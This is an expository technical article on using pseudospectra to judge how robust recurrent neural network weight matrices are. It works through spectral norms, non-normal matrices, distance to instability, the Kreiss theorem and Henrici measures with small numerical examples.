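# Pseudospectra as a test of robustness for neural network weight matrices

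## Weight matrices, eigenvalues and kinds of robustness

The pseudospectrum of a square matrix is the set of all eigenvalues that the matrix can have when its entries change by a small amount. It comes from numerical analysis, where it is used for matrices whose eigenvalues alone give a misleading idea of their behavior. *Pseudospectra Introduction*, a web guide hosted at the University of Oxford, lists fluid flow, Markov chains and high-powered lasers among the areas where such matrices occur. Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, proposed the pseudospectrum as a test for trained recurrent neural networks. They worried that a network can look stable from its eigenvalues even though a tiny change to its weights would make it unstable.

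Judging that proposal takes a little linear algebra and a definition of "robust", and choosing that definition is a good part of the difficulty.

### From weights to a recurrent network

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number called its activity, and weights, which set how strongly one unit influences another. A weight matrix W contains the weights between two groups of units, with the entry in row i and column j multiplying the activity of unit j on its way to unit i. A feedforward layer takes a vector x of activities and computes σ(Wx + b), where b is a vector of constants called the bias and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common choice for σ is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

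In a feedforward network, the data pass through each layer once, and every layer has its own matrix. Many of these matrices aren't square, so they have no eigenvalues. For example, a layer that takes in 784 pixel values and feeds 100 units has a 100 × 784 matrix.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, the hidden state. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, write one step of it as

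x_t = Wσ(x_{t−1}) + W_in u_t + b

where x_t is the hidden state at step t, u_t is the input at that step, W_in holds the input weights and W is the recurrent weight matrix. Textbooks more often put σ around the whole right-hand side, and the two forms are equivalent. Two features of the equation matter here. W turns a state into another state of the same size, so it is always square and always has eigenvalues. And the network applies the same W at every step, so a sequence of a thousand items means a thousand applications of one matrix.

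Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have replaced recurrent networks in many applications, but recurrent networks are still used. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, count deep state-space models, which include the language model Mamba, as recurrent networks.

### Spectral radius and spectral norm

An eigenvector of W is a nonzero vector v that W only rescales, so that Wv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can be complex, so people plot them as points in a plane. The set of all eigenvalues is the spectrum of W, and the largest of their absolute values is the spectral radius.

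Singular values instead measure how much W stretches vectors in a single application, regardless of the direction of the output. W maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions), and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which is never smaller than the spectral radius but can be much larger.

*Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, 2012) studies the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1). Its eigenvalues are about 0.977 and 0.123, so its spectral radius is about 0.977, but its spectral norm is about 10.06. Multiplying the vector (0, 1) by this matrix gives (10, 1.1), which is about ten times as long. A second multiplication gives (11, 1.09), which is slightly longer still. The vector then shrinks by about 2.3% a step, and it takes 107 steps in all to get back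 below its original length. Someone who knew only the spectral radius would have expected the vector to shrink from the start.

Eigenvalues are useful for recurrent networks because they describe the long-run effect of applying W repeatedly. Suppose the starting vector is a combination c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ of two eigenvectors. After k applications of W it becomes c₁λ₁ᵏv₁ + c₂λ₂ᵏv₂, and as k grows, the term whose eigenvalue is larger in absolute value dominates. For any square matrix, the kth root of the spectral norm of Wᵏ approaches the spectral radius as k grows. The powers of W therefore eventually decay to zero if the spectral radius is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1.

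This causes the best-known difficulty in training recurrent networks. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which is the derivative of the network's error with respect to that weight. The chain rule gives the effect of the state at an early step k on the error at a later step t by multiplying t − k Jacobians, one for each step in between. Each Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one state changes the next, and it combines W with the slopes of σ at the current state. Without σ, the network is linear and the product is a power of W. If the spectral radius is below 1, the long-range parts of the gradient vanish, and the network can't learn from events far in the past. They can explode only if the radius is above 1. *go-mHC* (2026) applies the same argument to depth instead of time, for a network in which n layers share one matrix.

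With the nonlinearity included, each step has a different Jacobian, and the eigenvalues of these Jacobians don't determine how their product behaves. Pascanu and colleagues therefore use the spectral norm of the weight matrix instead. If the slope of σ never exceeds γ, a spectral norm below 1/γ is enough to make the long-range gradient vanish. The bound γ is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid.

The two quantities are easy to confuse. In the 2012 preprint of the same paper, Pascanu and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue in this condition, although the proof requires the largest singular value. They corrected this in the published version. Sengupta and Friston likewise describe the spectral norm as the "principal eigenvalue". For the matrix above, the largest singular value is 10.06 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.977.

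### Normal and non-normal matrices

Confusing the spectral norm with the spectral radius does no harm when a matrix is normal. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another or, equivalently, if it commutes with its conjugate transpose. Symmetric matrices, diagonal matrices and rotations are all normal. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so its spectral norm equals its spectral radius, and repeated multiplication by the matrix cannot make a vector grow first and decay later. All other matrices are non-normal, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a weight matrix towards being normal.

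The example matrix W is highly non-normal, with eigenvectors only about 5 degrees apart. Writing the vector (0, 1) as a sum of vectors along these two directions therefore takes a piece of length 11.8 along one and a piece of length 11.7 pointing almost the opposite way. The two pieces nearly cancel, leaving a vector of length 1. The shorter piece belongs to the eigenvalue 0.123, so a single application of W removes most of it, while the other piece barely shrinks. This loss of cancellation alone makes the vector grow temporarily to a length of 10 or 11, even though no eigenvalue is above 1.

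Non-normality can also make eigenvalues very sensitive to small changes in a matrix, which bears directly on the 2018 proposal. In the example, changing the entry −0.012 to −0.010 moves the larger eigenvalue from 0.977 to exactly 1, the border between decay and growth. That is a change of only 0.002 in a matrix whose largest entry is 10. In a normal matrix, a change of spectral norm ε can't move any eigenvalue by more than ε, so a normal matrix with the same two eigenvalues would need a change of about 0.023, more than eleven times as large, to reach the border. A plot of the pseudospectrum would show this difference between the two matrices, which can't be seen from their eigenvalues alone.

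### Stability, weight robustness and input robustness

So far, "small change" has meant a change to a state in some paragraphs and a change to a weight in others. For a network, these are different kinds of change, and a change to the input is a third.

A network is stable if the effect of a small change to its hidden state dies away over time while the weights stay fixed. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use a stricter definition, which requires each step to bring any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor, whatever the input. For a tanh network, a spectral norm below 1 guarantees this. They trained a plain recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, then retrained it while forcing the spectral norm below 1 after every update. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 146.7 without the constraint and 143.5 with it, so the constraint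 did not hurt prediction here. But a corresponding constraint raised the perplexity of an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect its memory, from 95.7 to 113.2. Strictly stable networks can't hold long-term memories, because the effect of any input fades over time.

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees much less. Yildiz and colleagues put their 2 × 2 matrix into a tanh network with no input. After a small disturbance from zero, the network returns to zero, as the eigenvalues predict. After a large one, it can settle at one of two other resting points, near (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438), which the eigenvalues don't predict.

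Weight robustness is how little a network's behaviour changes when its weights change slightly. It matters for analog chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, because imperfections in the devices alter the stored weights. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *HPD*, simulated this by adding random noise to the weights of Mamba models. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the perplexity of the smallest model, which has 130 million parameters, rose from about 36 to about 45. Larger models degraded less. When the researchers added noise to one type of component at a time, noise on the recurrent matrix had little effect, but noise on the output projection, the layer that maps the model's internal state to its output, did serious damage. This weakens the case for testing the recurrent matrix. A single targeted fault can also be harmful. Anand and Pappas (2026), in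 *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, cite an experiment in which flipping one well-chosen bit reduced a state-space model's accuracy from 74.64% to 0%.

A stable network is not necessarily robust to weight changes. Zucchet and Orvieto show why with a single linear unit that multiplies its state by a number λ and adds the next input. The unit is stable for any λ between 0 and 1. For uncorrelated random inputs of variance 1, their formulas give a typical state size of 2.3 at λ = 0.9 and 7.1 at λ = 0.99, while the typical sensitivity of the state to a change in λ rises from about 16 to about 500. Sensitivity rises because a unit with longer memory carries the effects of a weight change through more past steps, and these effects accumulate. The weight λ is a 1 × 1 matrix, which is always normal, so non-normality is not the only thing that makes networks fragile.

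In machine learning, "robustness" usually means input robustness, where the weights stay fixed and someone changes the data. The standard example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly until an attacker alters the pixels by an amount too small for a person to see. In a recurrent network, such a change also alters the hidden state, which carries it into later steps. *ARB4WM* (2026) describes attacks on agents that rely on a learned recurrent model of their surroundings. Tampering with every other video frame still did substantial damage, apparently because one clean frame wasn't enough for the state to recover. This links input robustness to stability. Anand and Pappas, who tampered with the data going into a time-series forecaster, likewise derive error bounds in which instability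 makes the attacker's job easier.

The literature does not keep these meanings separate. Levene and Harris (2026) state theirs in the title, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, use "robustness" for resistance to noise that enters the hidden state at every moment, which is closer to stability. They also plot pseudospectra of their recurrent weights, so the tool is in current use. Sengupta and Friston write about robustness to tiny changes in the weight matrix and robustness to adversarial attacks as though a single test could cover both. Even for input changes alone, Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes several definitions, including one that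 requires the prediction to stay correct and another that requires only that it stay the same. Liu blames confusion between these definitions for claims that only seem to contradict each other.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) notes a large literature on corrupted inputs but only a few papers on random noise in the weights, which is closest to the kind of perturbation a pseudospectrum describes.

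We can probably learn different things about stability, weight robustness and input robustness from a plot of a weight matrix's perturbed eigenvalues. The plot seems most relevant to weight robustness because it describes changes to the matrix W, but it shows where the eigenvalues move rather than how the network's output changes. Its relevance to stability depends on how closely the nonlinear network behaves like its matrix. Its connection to input robustness is less direct because the input enters through a separate matrix, W_in, so any conclusion about adversarially altered images requires further steps.

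## What the pseudospectrum is and what it proves about a matrix

The matrix of Yildiz and colleagues already had an eigenvalue close to 1, but eigenvalues much further from 1 can be fragile too. Let W be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, so its powers eventually shrink by about half at each step. If the zero in the lower left corner becomes δ, the eigenvalues become 0.5 ± √(10δ), so δ = 0.025 moves one of them to 1. The only normal matrix whose eigenvalues are both 0.5 is 0.5 times the identity matrix, and moving one of its eigenvalues to 1 takes a change of spectral norm 0.5, twenty times as large. W is the running example below because most quantities in the theory have a short formula for it.

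### Three equivalent definitions

The obvious way to study sensitivity is to pick a change to the matrix and compute where the eigenvalues go. Pseudospectra reverse this. For each point z in the complex plane, one works out the smallest change to W that makes z an eigenvalue, and the ε-pseudospectrum is the set of points for which a change of spectral norm below ε is enough. Trefethen (2018), in *Nonnormality and pseudospectra*, gives three equivalent conditions for z to belong to it:

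1. z is an eigenvalue of W + E for some matrix E with ‖E‖ < ε.
2. ‖(zI − W)⁻¹‖ > 1/ε.
3. The smallest singular value of zI − W is below ε.

Here ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix in the second condition is the resolvent. A number z is an eigenvalue of W exactly when zI − W has no inverse, in which case we treat the norm of the resolvent as infinite. The second and third conditions therefore describe points where zI − W is close to having no inverse.

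These two conditions agree because the norm of the inverse of a matrix M is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of M. That singular value is the smallest length that Mv can have when v has length 1. If that length is s, the inverse stretches some vector by a factor of 1/s and stretches none by more.

The first condition implies the third. If z is an eigenvalue of W + E, then (W + E)v = zv for some unit vector v, so (zI − W)v = Ev. Since Ev has norm at most ‖E‖ < ε, the smallest singular value of zI − W is below ε.

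*Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems* (Embree and Carden, 2012) proves the converse by constructing the change E. Take a vector v of length 1 such that (zI − W)v has length s, with s below ε. Let r = (zI − W)v and E = rv*, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v. This E has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, and its spectral norm is s because r has length s and v has length 1. Since v*v = 1, Ev = r = zv − Wv. Hence (W + E)v = zv, and z is an eigenvalue of W + E. The smallest singular value of zI − W is therefore the spectral norm of the smallest change that makes z an eigenvalue.

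In the example, for z = 1, multiplying the vector (1, 0.05) by W gives (1, 0.025). Only the second entry changes, by 0.025, so the vector is almost an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. After scaling the vector to length 1, the recipe produces an E with rows (0, 0) and (0.0249, 0.0012), and W + E has an eigenvalue at exactly 1. The norm of this E is 0.02497. The best choice of v reduces the norm to 0.02494, so changing the single entry by 0.025 was already within 0.3% of the smallest perturbation that produces this eigenvalue.

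For this W, the two singular values of zI − W multiply to |z − 0.5|², the absolute value of the determinant. Their squares add up to 2|z − 0.5|² + 100, the sum of the squared entries. They therefore differ by 10, and the smaller one is √(25 + |z − 0.5|²) − 5. This is below ε when z is less than √(ε² + 10ε) from 0.5, so the ε-pseudospectrum is a disc around 0.5 with a radius of 0.032 for ε = 0.0001, 0.32 for ε = 0.01 and 1.005 for ε = 0.1.

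The definitions allow E to have complex entries, although the weights of a network are real. The ε-pseudospectrum of the 1 × 1 matrix with entry 0.5, for instance, is a disc, but real changes can only move the eigenvalue along the real line. For a real matrix and a real z, the smallest E that makes z an eigenvalue can be chosen to be real, so allowing complex entries makes no difference at z = 1, the point of concern in the example. At non-real z, the pseudospectrum can overstate what real changes to the weights could do.

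Pseudospectra are less fragile than eigenvalues. Jensen (2009) points out in *Lecture Notes on Spectra and Pseudospectra of Matrices and Operators* that they would otherwise be of little value. If W changes by a matrix of norm η, the new ε-pseudospectrum contains the old (ε − η)-pseudospectrum and lies inside the old (ε + η)-pseudospectrum. The proof needs only the first definition and the fact that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms.

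### Normal matrices and the Bauer–Fike bound

For any matrix, the ε-pseudospectrum contains the discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues, because adding δI to the matrix moves every eigenvalue by δ and has norm |δ|. For a normal matrix, it contains nothing else. A normal matrix W can be written as UΛU*, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and the columns of U are orthonormal eigenvectors. Multiplying by U or U* preserves lengths, so zI − W has the same singular values as zI − Λ. These are the distances from z to the eigenvalues, so the smallest is below ε exactly when z is within ε of an eigenvalue.

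When a normal matrix is perturbed by a change of norm ε, each new eigenvalue lies within ε of some old one. If the discs of radius ε around the different old eigenvalues don't overlap, the new eigenvalues also pair off one-to-one with the old ones within that distance, so each eigenvalue moves by at most ε. Embree and Carden warn that this pairing can fail when the discs overlap. They reproduce a 3 × 3 example by Gerd Krause in which the change has norm 1.44, yet every one-to-one pairing leaves some eigenvalue at least 1.46 from its partner.

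If a non-normal matrix W has a full set of eigenvectors, the Bauer–Fike theorem limits how far its pseudospectrum can spread. Let V be the matrix with these eigenvectors as its columns. Its condition number, κ(V) = ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖, is 1 when the eigenvectors are orthonormal and grows as they come closer to being linearly dependent. By the theorem, the ε-pseudospectrum lies inside the discs of radius κ(V)ε around the eigenvalues. This holds because the resolvent equals V(zI − Λ)⁻¹V⁻¹, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, so its norm is at most κ(V) divided by the distance from z to the nearest eigenvalue.

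The Bauer–Fike bound is fairly close for the 2 × 2 matrix of Yildiz and colleagues. With eigenvectors of length 1, κ(V) is about 23.5. The larger eigenvalue is 0.023 from the unit circle, so no change with norm below 0.023/23.5, or about 0.00097, can make the matrix unstable. The true threshold is about 0.0020, roughly twice what the bound gives.

Non-normality can be a problem even in networks without very large weights. Both 2 × 2 examples contain an entry of 10, but Jensen gives an n × n example with no entry above 1. It has 1 in every position just above the diagonal, 1/4 in every position just below it and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are real and lie between −1 and 1, but κ(V) is 2ⁿ⁻¹ because each step along the chain of units multiplies it by 2. That is about 17 million for n = 25 and 6 × 10²⁹ for n = 100.

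Bauer–Fike gives no information about the running example, because all eigenvectors of W point along (1, 0). That leaves no second column for V, so κ(V) is effectively infinite. Such a matrix is called defective. Embree and Carden show that near a defective eigenvalue, the radius of the pseudospectrum scales like ε^(1/d) for small ε, where d is the size of the eigenvalue's largest Jordan block (a block with only one independent eigenvector). For W, d is 2 and the radius is about √(10ε), so a change of 0.0001 can move an eigenvalue by 0.032, more than 300 times as far.

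### Pseudospectral radius and distance to instability

For a recurrent network, the important boundary is the unit circle. The pseudospectral radius ρ_ε(W) is the largest absolute value of any point in the ε-pseudospectrum. (Strictly, it is the supremum, because the definition excludes the edge of the set.) In the example, it is 0.5 + √(ε² + 10ε).

The distance to instability of a stable matrix is the spectral norm of the smallest change that puts an eigenvalue on the unit circle. It equals both the largest ε for which the ε-pseudospectrum stays inside the unit disc and the minimum, over z on the unit circle, of the smallest singular value of zI − W. For W, the minimum occurs at z = 1, the point on the circle closest to the eigenvalue 0.5, and the distance is √25.25 − 5, or 0.0249. For 0.5 times the identity, the distance is 0.5.

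The distance to instability is a worst-case measure. A small distance means that some small change makes the matrix unstable, but it does not determine how many changes of the same size do. For example, changing the upper right entry of W from 10 to 10.025 is as large a change as the one that makes W unstable, but it leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5.

No eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds its spectral norm in absolute value, and ‖W + E‖ is at most ‖W‖ + ‖E‖, so the pseudospectral radius ρ_ε(W) is at most ‖W‖ + ε. It is at least the spectral radius plus ε, because every pseudospectrum contains the discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. The two bounds coincide for a normal matrix. For W at ε = 0.1 they are 0.6 and 10.12, and the true value is 1.505. The upper bound implies that a matrix with a spectral norm below 1 has a distance to instability of at least 1 − ‖W‖. The constraint that Miller and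 Hardt imposed on their networks to make them stable therefore also gives some margin against changes to the recurrent weights, though the margin may be very small if the norm is close to 1.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number c > 0 also has a predictable effect. The ε-pseudospectrum of cW is c times the (ε/c)-pseudospectrum of W, because z is an eigenvalue of cW + E exactly when z/c is an eigenvalue of W + E/c, and the norm of E/c is ‖E‖/c. For example, the 0.01-pseudospectrum of 0.1W is the 0.1-pseudospectrum of W shrunk to one tenth of its size, which gives a disc around 0.05 with a radius of about 0.1.

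The division of ε by c matters for one of the claims in the 2018 study, but Caravelli (2025) omits it from the rule in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*. Without it, the rule fails even for a 1 × 1 matrix, because doubling the entry doubles the eigenvalue but the disc around the eigenvalue still has radius ε.

### Powers of a matrix and the Kreiss theorem

Besides describing what happens when W changes, the pseudospectrum limits what W does when left unchanged. This part of the theory concerns stability.

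The kth power of the example matrix has 0.5ᵏ on the diagonal and 10k × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹ in the upper right corner. The norms of the first four powers are about 10.02, 10.01, 7.5 and 5.0, and the norm first drops below 1 at the eighth power. This temporary growth, called transient growth, also occurs in the matrix of Yildiz and colleagues.

Embree and Carden give a short proof that a far-reaching pseudospectrum forces such growth. Let M be the largest norm among all the powers of W, including W⁰ = I. For |z| > 1, the resolvent (zI − W)⁻¹ equals I/z + W/z² + W²/z³ + …, so its norm is at most M(1/|z| + 1/|z|² + …) = M/(|z| − 1). Rearranging gives M ≥ (|z| − 1)‖(zI − W)⁻¹‖ for every such z.

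The Kreiss constant K is the supremum of the right-hand side. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, also gives it as the supremum of (ρ_ε(W) − 1)/ε over all ε, where ρ_ε(W) is the pseudospectral radius. This ratio is the distance the pseudospectrum extends beyond the unit disc, divided by ε. A normal matrix with a spectral radius of at most 1 has K = 1. For W, the disc at ε = 0.1 reaches 1.505, which gives a ratio of about 5.05. No other ε gives a noticeably larger ratio, so K is about 5.05.

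The Kreiss theorem, for an n × n matrix, bounds the peak from both sides:

K ≤ sup‖Wᵏ‖ ≤ e·n·K

where the supremum is over all k ≥ 0 and e is 2.718…. In the example the three numbers are 5.05, 10.02 and 27.5.

Half of the upper bound follows easily from Cauchy's integral formula, which gives Wᵏ as the average of zᵏ⁺¹(zI − W)⁻¹ over any circle around the origin that encloses all the eigenvalues. If the circle's radius R is above 1, the norm of the resolvent on it is at most K/(R − 1), so ‖Wᵏ‖ is at most Rᵏ⁺¹K/(R − 1). Setting R = 1 + 1/(k + 1) gives the bound e(k + 1)K. This bound is good for small k but useless for large k, and the hard part is replacing k + 1 by n. Kreiss's original 1962 theorem had a factor of roughly c to the power nⁿ for some constant c. According to Mitchell, mathematicians took nearly thirty years and at least nine improvements to reduce it to e·n, which Spijker achieved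 in 1991.

Even with this factor, the bounds are far apart for a matrix of realistic size. For a network with 1,000 recurrent units, e·n is about 2,718, so a Kreiss constant of 5 only places the peak between 5 and about 13,600. A large K proves that some disturbance of the state will grow substantially in the linear system, but a moderate K is much weaker evidence that none will.

The integral argument also connects transient growth to the distance to instability. If the circle's radius R is the pseudospectral radius ρ_ε(W), the norm of the resolvent on the circle is at most 1/ε, so ‖Wᵏ‖ ≤ ρ_ε(W)ᵏ⁺¹/ε for every k and every ε. The distance to instability is the ε at which the pseudospectrum first touches the unit circle. At that ε, ρ_ε(W) is 1, so no power of W can have a norm above 1/ε, which here is 1/0.0249, or about 40. A stable matrix that is far from instability therefore can't amplify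 much. The converse is false, since 0.99 times the identity never amplifies anything but is only 0.01 from instability.

In continuous time, where the state follows dx/dt = Wx, the imaginary axis replaces the unit circle, and a matrix is stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The Kreiss constant is then the maximum, over all ε > 0, of the largest real part in the ε-pseudospectrum divided by ε. As in discrete time, the peak of ‖e^(tW)‖ for t ≥ 0 is at least the Kreiss constant and at most e·n times it.

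Pseudospectra don't completely determine the size of a matrix's powers. Embree and Carden describe Greenbaum and Trefethen's example of two 5 × 5 matrices with the same ε-pseudospectrum for every ε but norms of 1 and √2. The second matrix gets its larger norm from a 2 × 2 block whose pseudospectrum always lies inside that of the 3 × 3 block both matrices share. Thomas Ransford later proved a much stronger result. For any two sequences that could be the norms of a matrix's successive powers, starting from the second power, there are two matrices with identical pseudospectra whose powers follow those sequences for as many powers as one likes. These matrices are artificial, and the Kreiss bounds still apply to them. But someone who needs to know how the powers of a particular matrix grow should compute them instead of reading the growth off a plot.

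Trefethen, who helped popularise pseudospectra, thinks their main lesson is that the eigenvalues of a highly non-normal matrix can be a poor guide to its behavior. He calls the sensitivity of eigenvalues "NOT the main point". Sengupta and Friston's proposal relies mostly on that sensitivity, which is legitimate because the definition through W + E is an exact statement about changed weights. But the best-developed part of the theory, on transient growth, concerns a somewhat different question from theirs.

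### What single-number measures leave out

Researchers use three common measures to express how far a matrix is from normal as a single number, which is easier to report than a plot. The Henrici number, which Sengupta and Friston used, is the size of WW* − W*W divided by the size of W². The numerator is zero exactly when W is normal. To compute the Henrici departure, one subtracts the sum of the squared absolute values of the eigenvalues from the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared entries), divides by the squared Frobenius norm and takes the square root. For a nonzero matrix, the result is 0 if the matrix is normal and 1 if its eigenvalues are all zero. The third measure is the eigenvector condition number κ(V) from the Bauer–Fike theorem.

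Embree and Carden discuss the unscaled Henrici departure, the norm of WW* − W*W and the distance to the nearest normal matrix, and conclude that "None of these measures is of much use in practice." Four small matrices show why. The first two are W and 0.1W. The third, the "chain", is a 4 × 4 matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 2 in the three positions just above it, so that unit 4 feeds unit 3, unit 3 feeds unit 2 and unit 2 feeds unit 1. The fourth, the "fan", also has 0.5 on the diagonal, but its three 2s fill the rest of the first row, so that units 2, 3 and 4 all feed unit 1 directly. The Henrici numbers in the table use spectral norms.

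| Matrix | Henrici number | Henrici departure | Distance to instability | Largest norm of any power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9.99 | 0.998 | 0.0249 | 10.0 |
| 0.1W | 9.99 | 0.998 | 0.574 | 1.0 |
| Chain | 0.73 | 0.961 | 0.0073 | 21.2 |
| Fan | 3.45 | 0.961 | 0.071 | 3.5 |

Neither Henrici measure is defined relative to the unit circle, and multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change either one, so they can't distinguish W from 0.1W. Yet W is close to instability and amplifies vectors tenfold, while 0.1W is far from instability and amplifies almost nothing.

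The Henrici departure also doesn't reflect how the weights are arranged. The chain and the fan have the same eigenvalues and the same entries in different places, so their departures are equal. But a signal can grow at three successive steps in the chain and only once in the fan, and the chain is about ten times closer to instability.

The Henrici number does worse here because it ranks the two in the wrong order. In the chain, units 2 and 3 receive as much as they pass on, so their contributions to WW* − W*W cancel and only the two ends of the chain contribute. The denominator can also be zero. For the matrix with rows (0, 0.001) and (0, 0), W² is zero and the Henrici number is infinite, although this matrix maps every vector almost to zero. Using Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms changes the figures but not the ranking.

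The eigenvector condition number κ(V) is infinite for all four matrices, so it cannot distinguish them. It is also sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing the lower right entry of W from 0.5 to 0.501 gives W two independent eigenvectors and lowers κ(V) from infinity to about 20,000, but hardly moves the pseudospectrum at the values of ε that matter here. With that κ(V), the Bauer–Fike bound on how far a change of 0.025 can move an eigenvalue is 500, while the actual figure is about 0.5. A small κ(V) is more informative. If the spectral radius is below 1, no power of the matrix can have a norm above κ(V), so a value near 1 rules out serious transient growth.

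The distance to instability and the Kreiss constant are also single numbers, but they avoid most of these problems because they are defined relative to the unit circle. They take more work to compute than the Henrici measures, and each describes only one property of the matrix. The distance to instability is the size of the smallest change that makes the matrix unstable, and the Kreiss constant bounds the largest temporary growth.

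### Origins in numerical analysis and fluid mechanics

At least five people or groups invented pseudospectra independently, according to Trefethen's *Computation of Pseudospectra* (1999). Jim Varah used the idea in work on computing eigenvalues, and Embree and Carden trace that work to a 1967 Stanford PhD thesis. Henry Landau at Bell Labs used it in 1975 for integral equations in laser theory. Sergei Godunov's group in Novosibirsk developed it in the 1980s, also for computing eigenvalues. Trefethen's papers began around 1990, and Hinrichsen and Pritchard followed in the early 1990s.

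James Demmel made the first computer plot of a pseudospectrum in 1987 while working on a question about robustness. Charles Van Loan's algorithm for finding the distance from a stable matrix to the nearest unstable one depended on a conjecture. Demmel found a family of counterexamples for which the algorithm could overestimate that distance by any amount. Researchers computed almost no other pseudospectra before 1990, but they computed dozens in the following decade.

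Engineers met the same problem when they tried to improve eigenvalues directly. Embree and Carden show a 55 × 55 model of flutter, a dangerous vibration, in a Boeing 767. The original system was unstable. Burke, Lewis and Overton worked with a stabilized version. All of its eigenvalues lie in the stable region, but disturbances still grow considerably before they die out.

The best-known application is in fluid mechanics. A small disturbance of a steady flow approximately obeys a linear equation, and by the classical criterion the flow is stable if all eigenvalues of that equation have negative real parts. Flow through a pipe meets this criterion at every speed, yet fast flow through real pipes becomes turbulent. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) addresses such discrepancies. According to *A New Direction in Hydrodynamic Stability*, a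 report on the same work, the linear equation can amplify certain small disturbances by a factor of around 100,000 even though its eigenvalues indicate decay. A disturbance that has grown this much is no longer small, so the nonlinear terms left out of the linear equation can dominate. Trefethen et al. (1999) extended the calculations from flow between plates to flow through pipes, and credit this new view to four papers by different groups between 1988 and 1993.

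According to Trefethen, analysis of transient growth was used throughout fluid mechanics by 2018, but most people who plotted the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix still did not plot its pseudospectra. Sengupta and Friston published their proposal for neural networks that year.

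## What carries over from the matrix to the network

The theory so far is about changing a matrix or applying it repeatedly. A network also has a nonlinearity, inputs and an output, and may have several weight matrices. The distance to instability carries over best to a network.

### Margins around a fixed point

Everything carries over from the matrix to a linear recurrent network. If two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same inputs, W multiplies the difference between them at every step. Any change to the recurrent weights that is smaller in norm than W's distance to instability is therefore guaranteed to leave the network stable. In the running example, where W has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), this distance is 0.0249. Control theorists call it the stability radius, and *On the Real Stability Radius of Sparse Systems* (Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2018) describes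 it as the same kind of worst-case guarantee.

A nonlinear network behaves like a linear one near a fixed point, a state that the network maps to itself while the input stays constant. The Jacobian there is W times a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. If a tanh network has no input and no bias, zero is a fixed point, every slope there is 1, and the Jacobian is W itself. Changing the recurrent weights doesn't move this fixed point, so the distance to instability of W is exactly the margin within which the fixed point stays stable.

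The margin is different at other fixed points. If the running example rests at a state where both slopes are 0.5, the Jacobian is 0.5W, and destabilizing that state would take a weight change of norm 0.22 if the fixed point did not move, about nine times as much as at zero. However, a weight change E moves the fixed point x* by (I − J)⁻¹Eσ(x*) to first order, where J is the Jacobian at x*, and this movement alters the slopes. The matrix (I − J)⁻¹ is the resolvent of J at z = 1, so the fixed point can move a long way when J nearly has an eigenvalue of 1. A guarantee therefore requires bounding the whole change in the Jacobian, including the change in slopes, and comparing that bound with J's distance to instability.

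Abduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, prove a result of this kind for controllers that rely on a learned linear model of a robot. Such a controller may stabilize the model but fail on the robot. They show that the robot is stable near its target if the model's error in first derivatives has a smaller norm than the distance to instability of the model's matrix. A system that fails this condition may still be stable. In simulations of four systems, all 40 controllers built the standard way had stable eigenvalues in the model but were unstable on the simulated system. All 40 controllers built to match the derivatives worked.

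A network with a single weight matrix can also have several fixed points with very different margins. In *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks*, Geneson (2025) constructs a continuous-time ReLU network of three neurons that inhibit one another. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) The network has one stable state in which all three neurons are active and another in which only neuron 2 is active. Only the weights among active neurons enter the Jacobian, so the two states have different Jacobians. With Geneson's weights, a change of norm 0.0015 can destabilize the first state, while the second remains stable under any change of norm below about 0.14, so a plot of the pseudospectrum of W can't show both margins.

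A pseudospectrum does not give the size of the region in which the linear approximation holds. The tanh network of Yildiz and colleagues had a stable fixed point at zero, yet a large disturbance sent it to a different fixed point. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, note that conditions guaranteeing a return from every starting state are often too conservative to use. They instead compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which the network provably returns.

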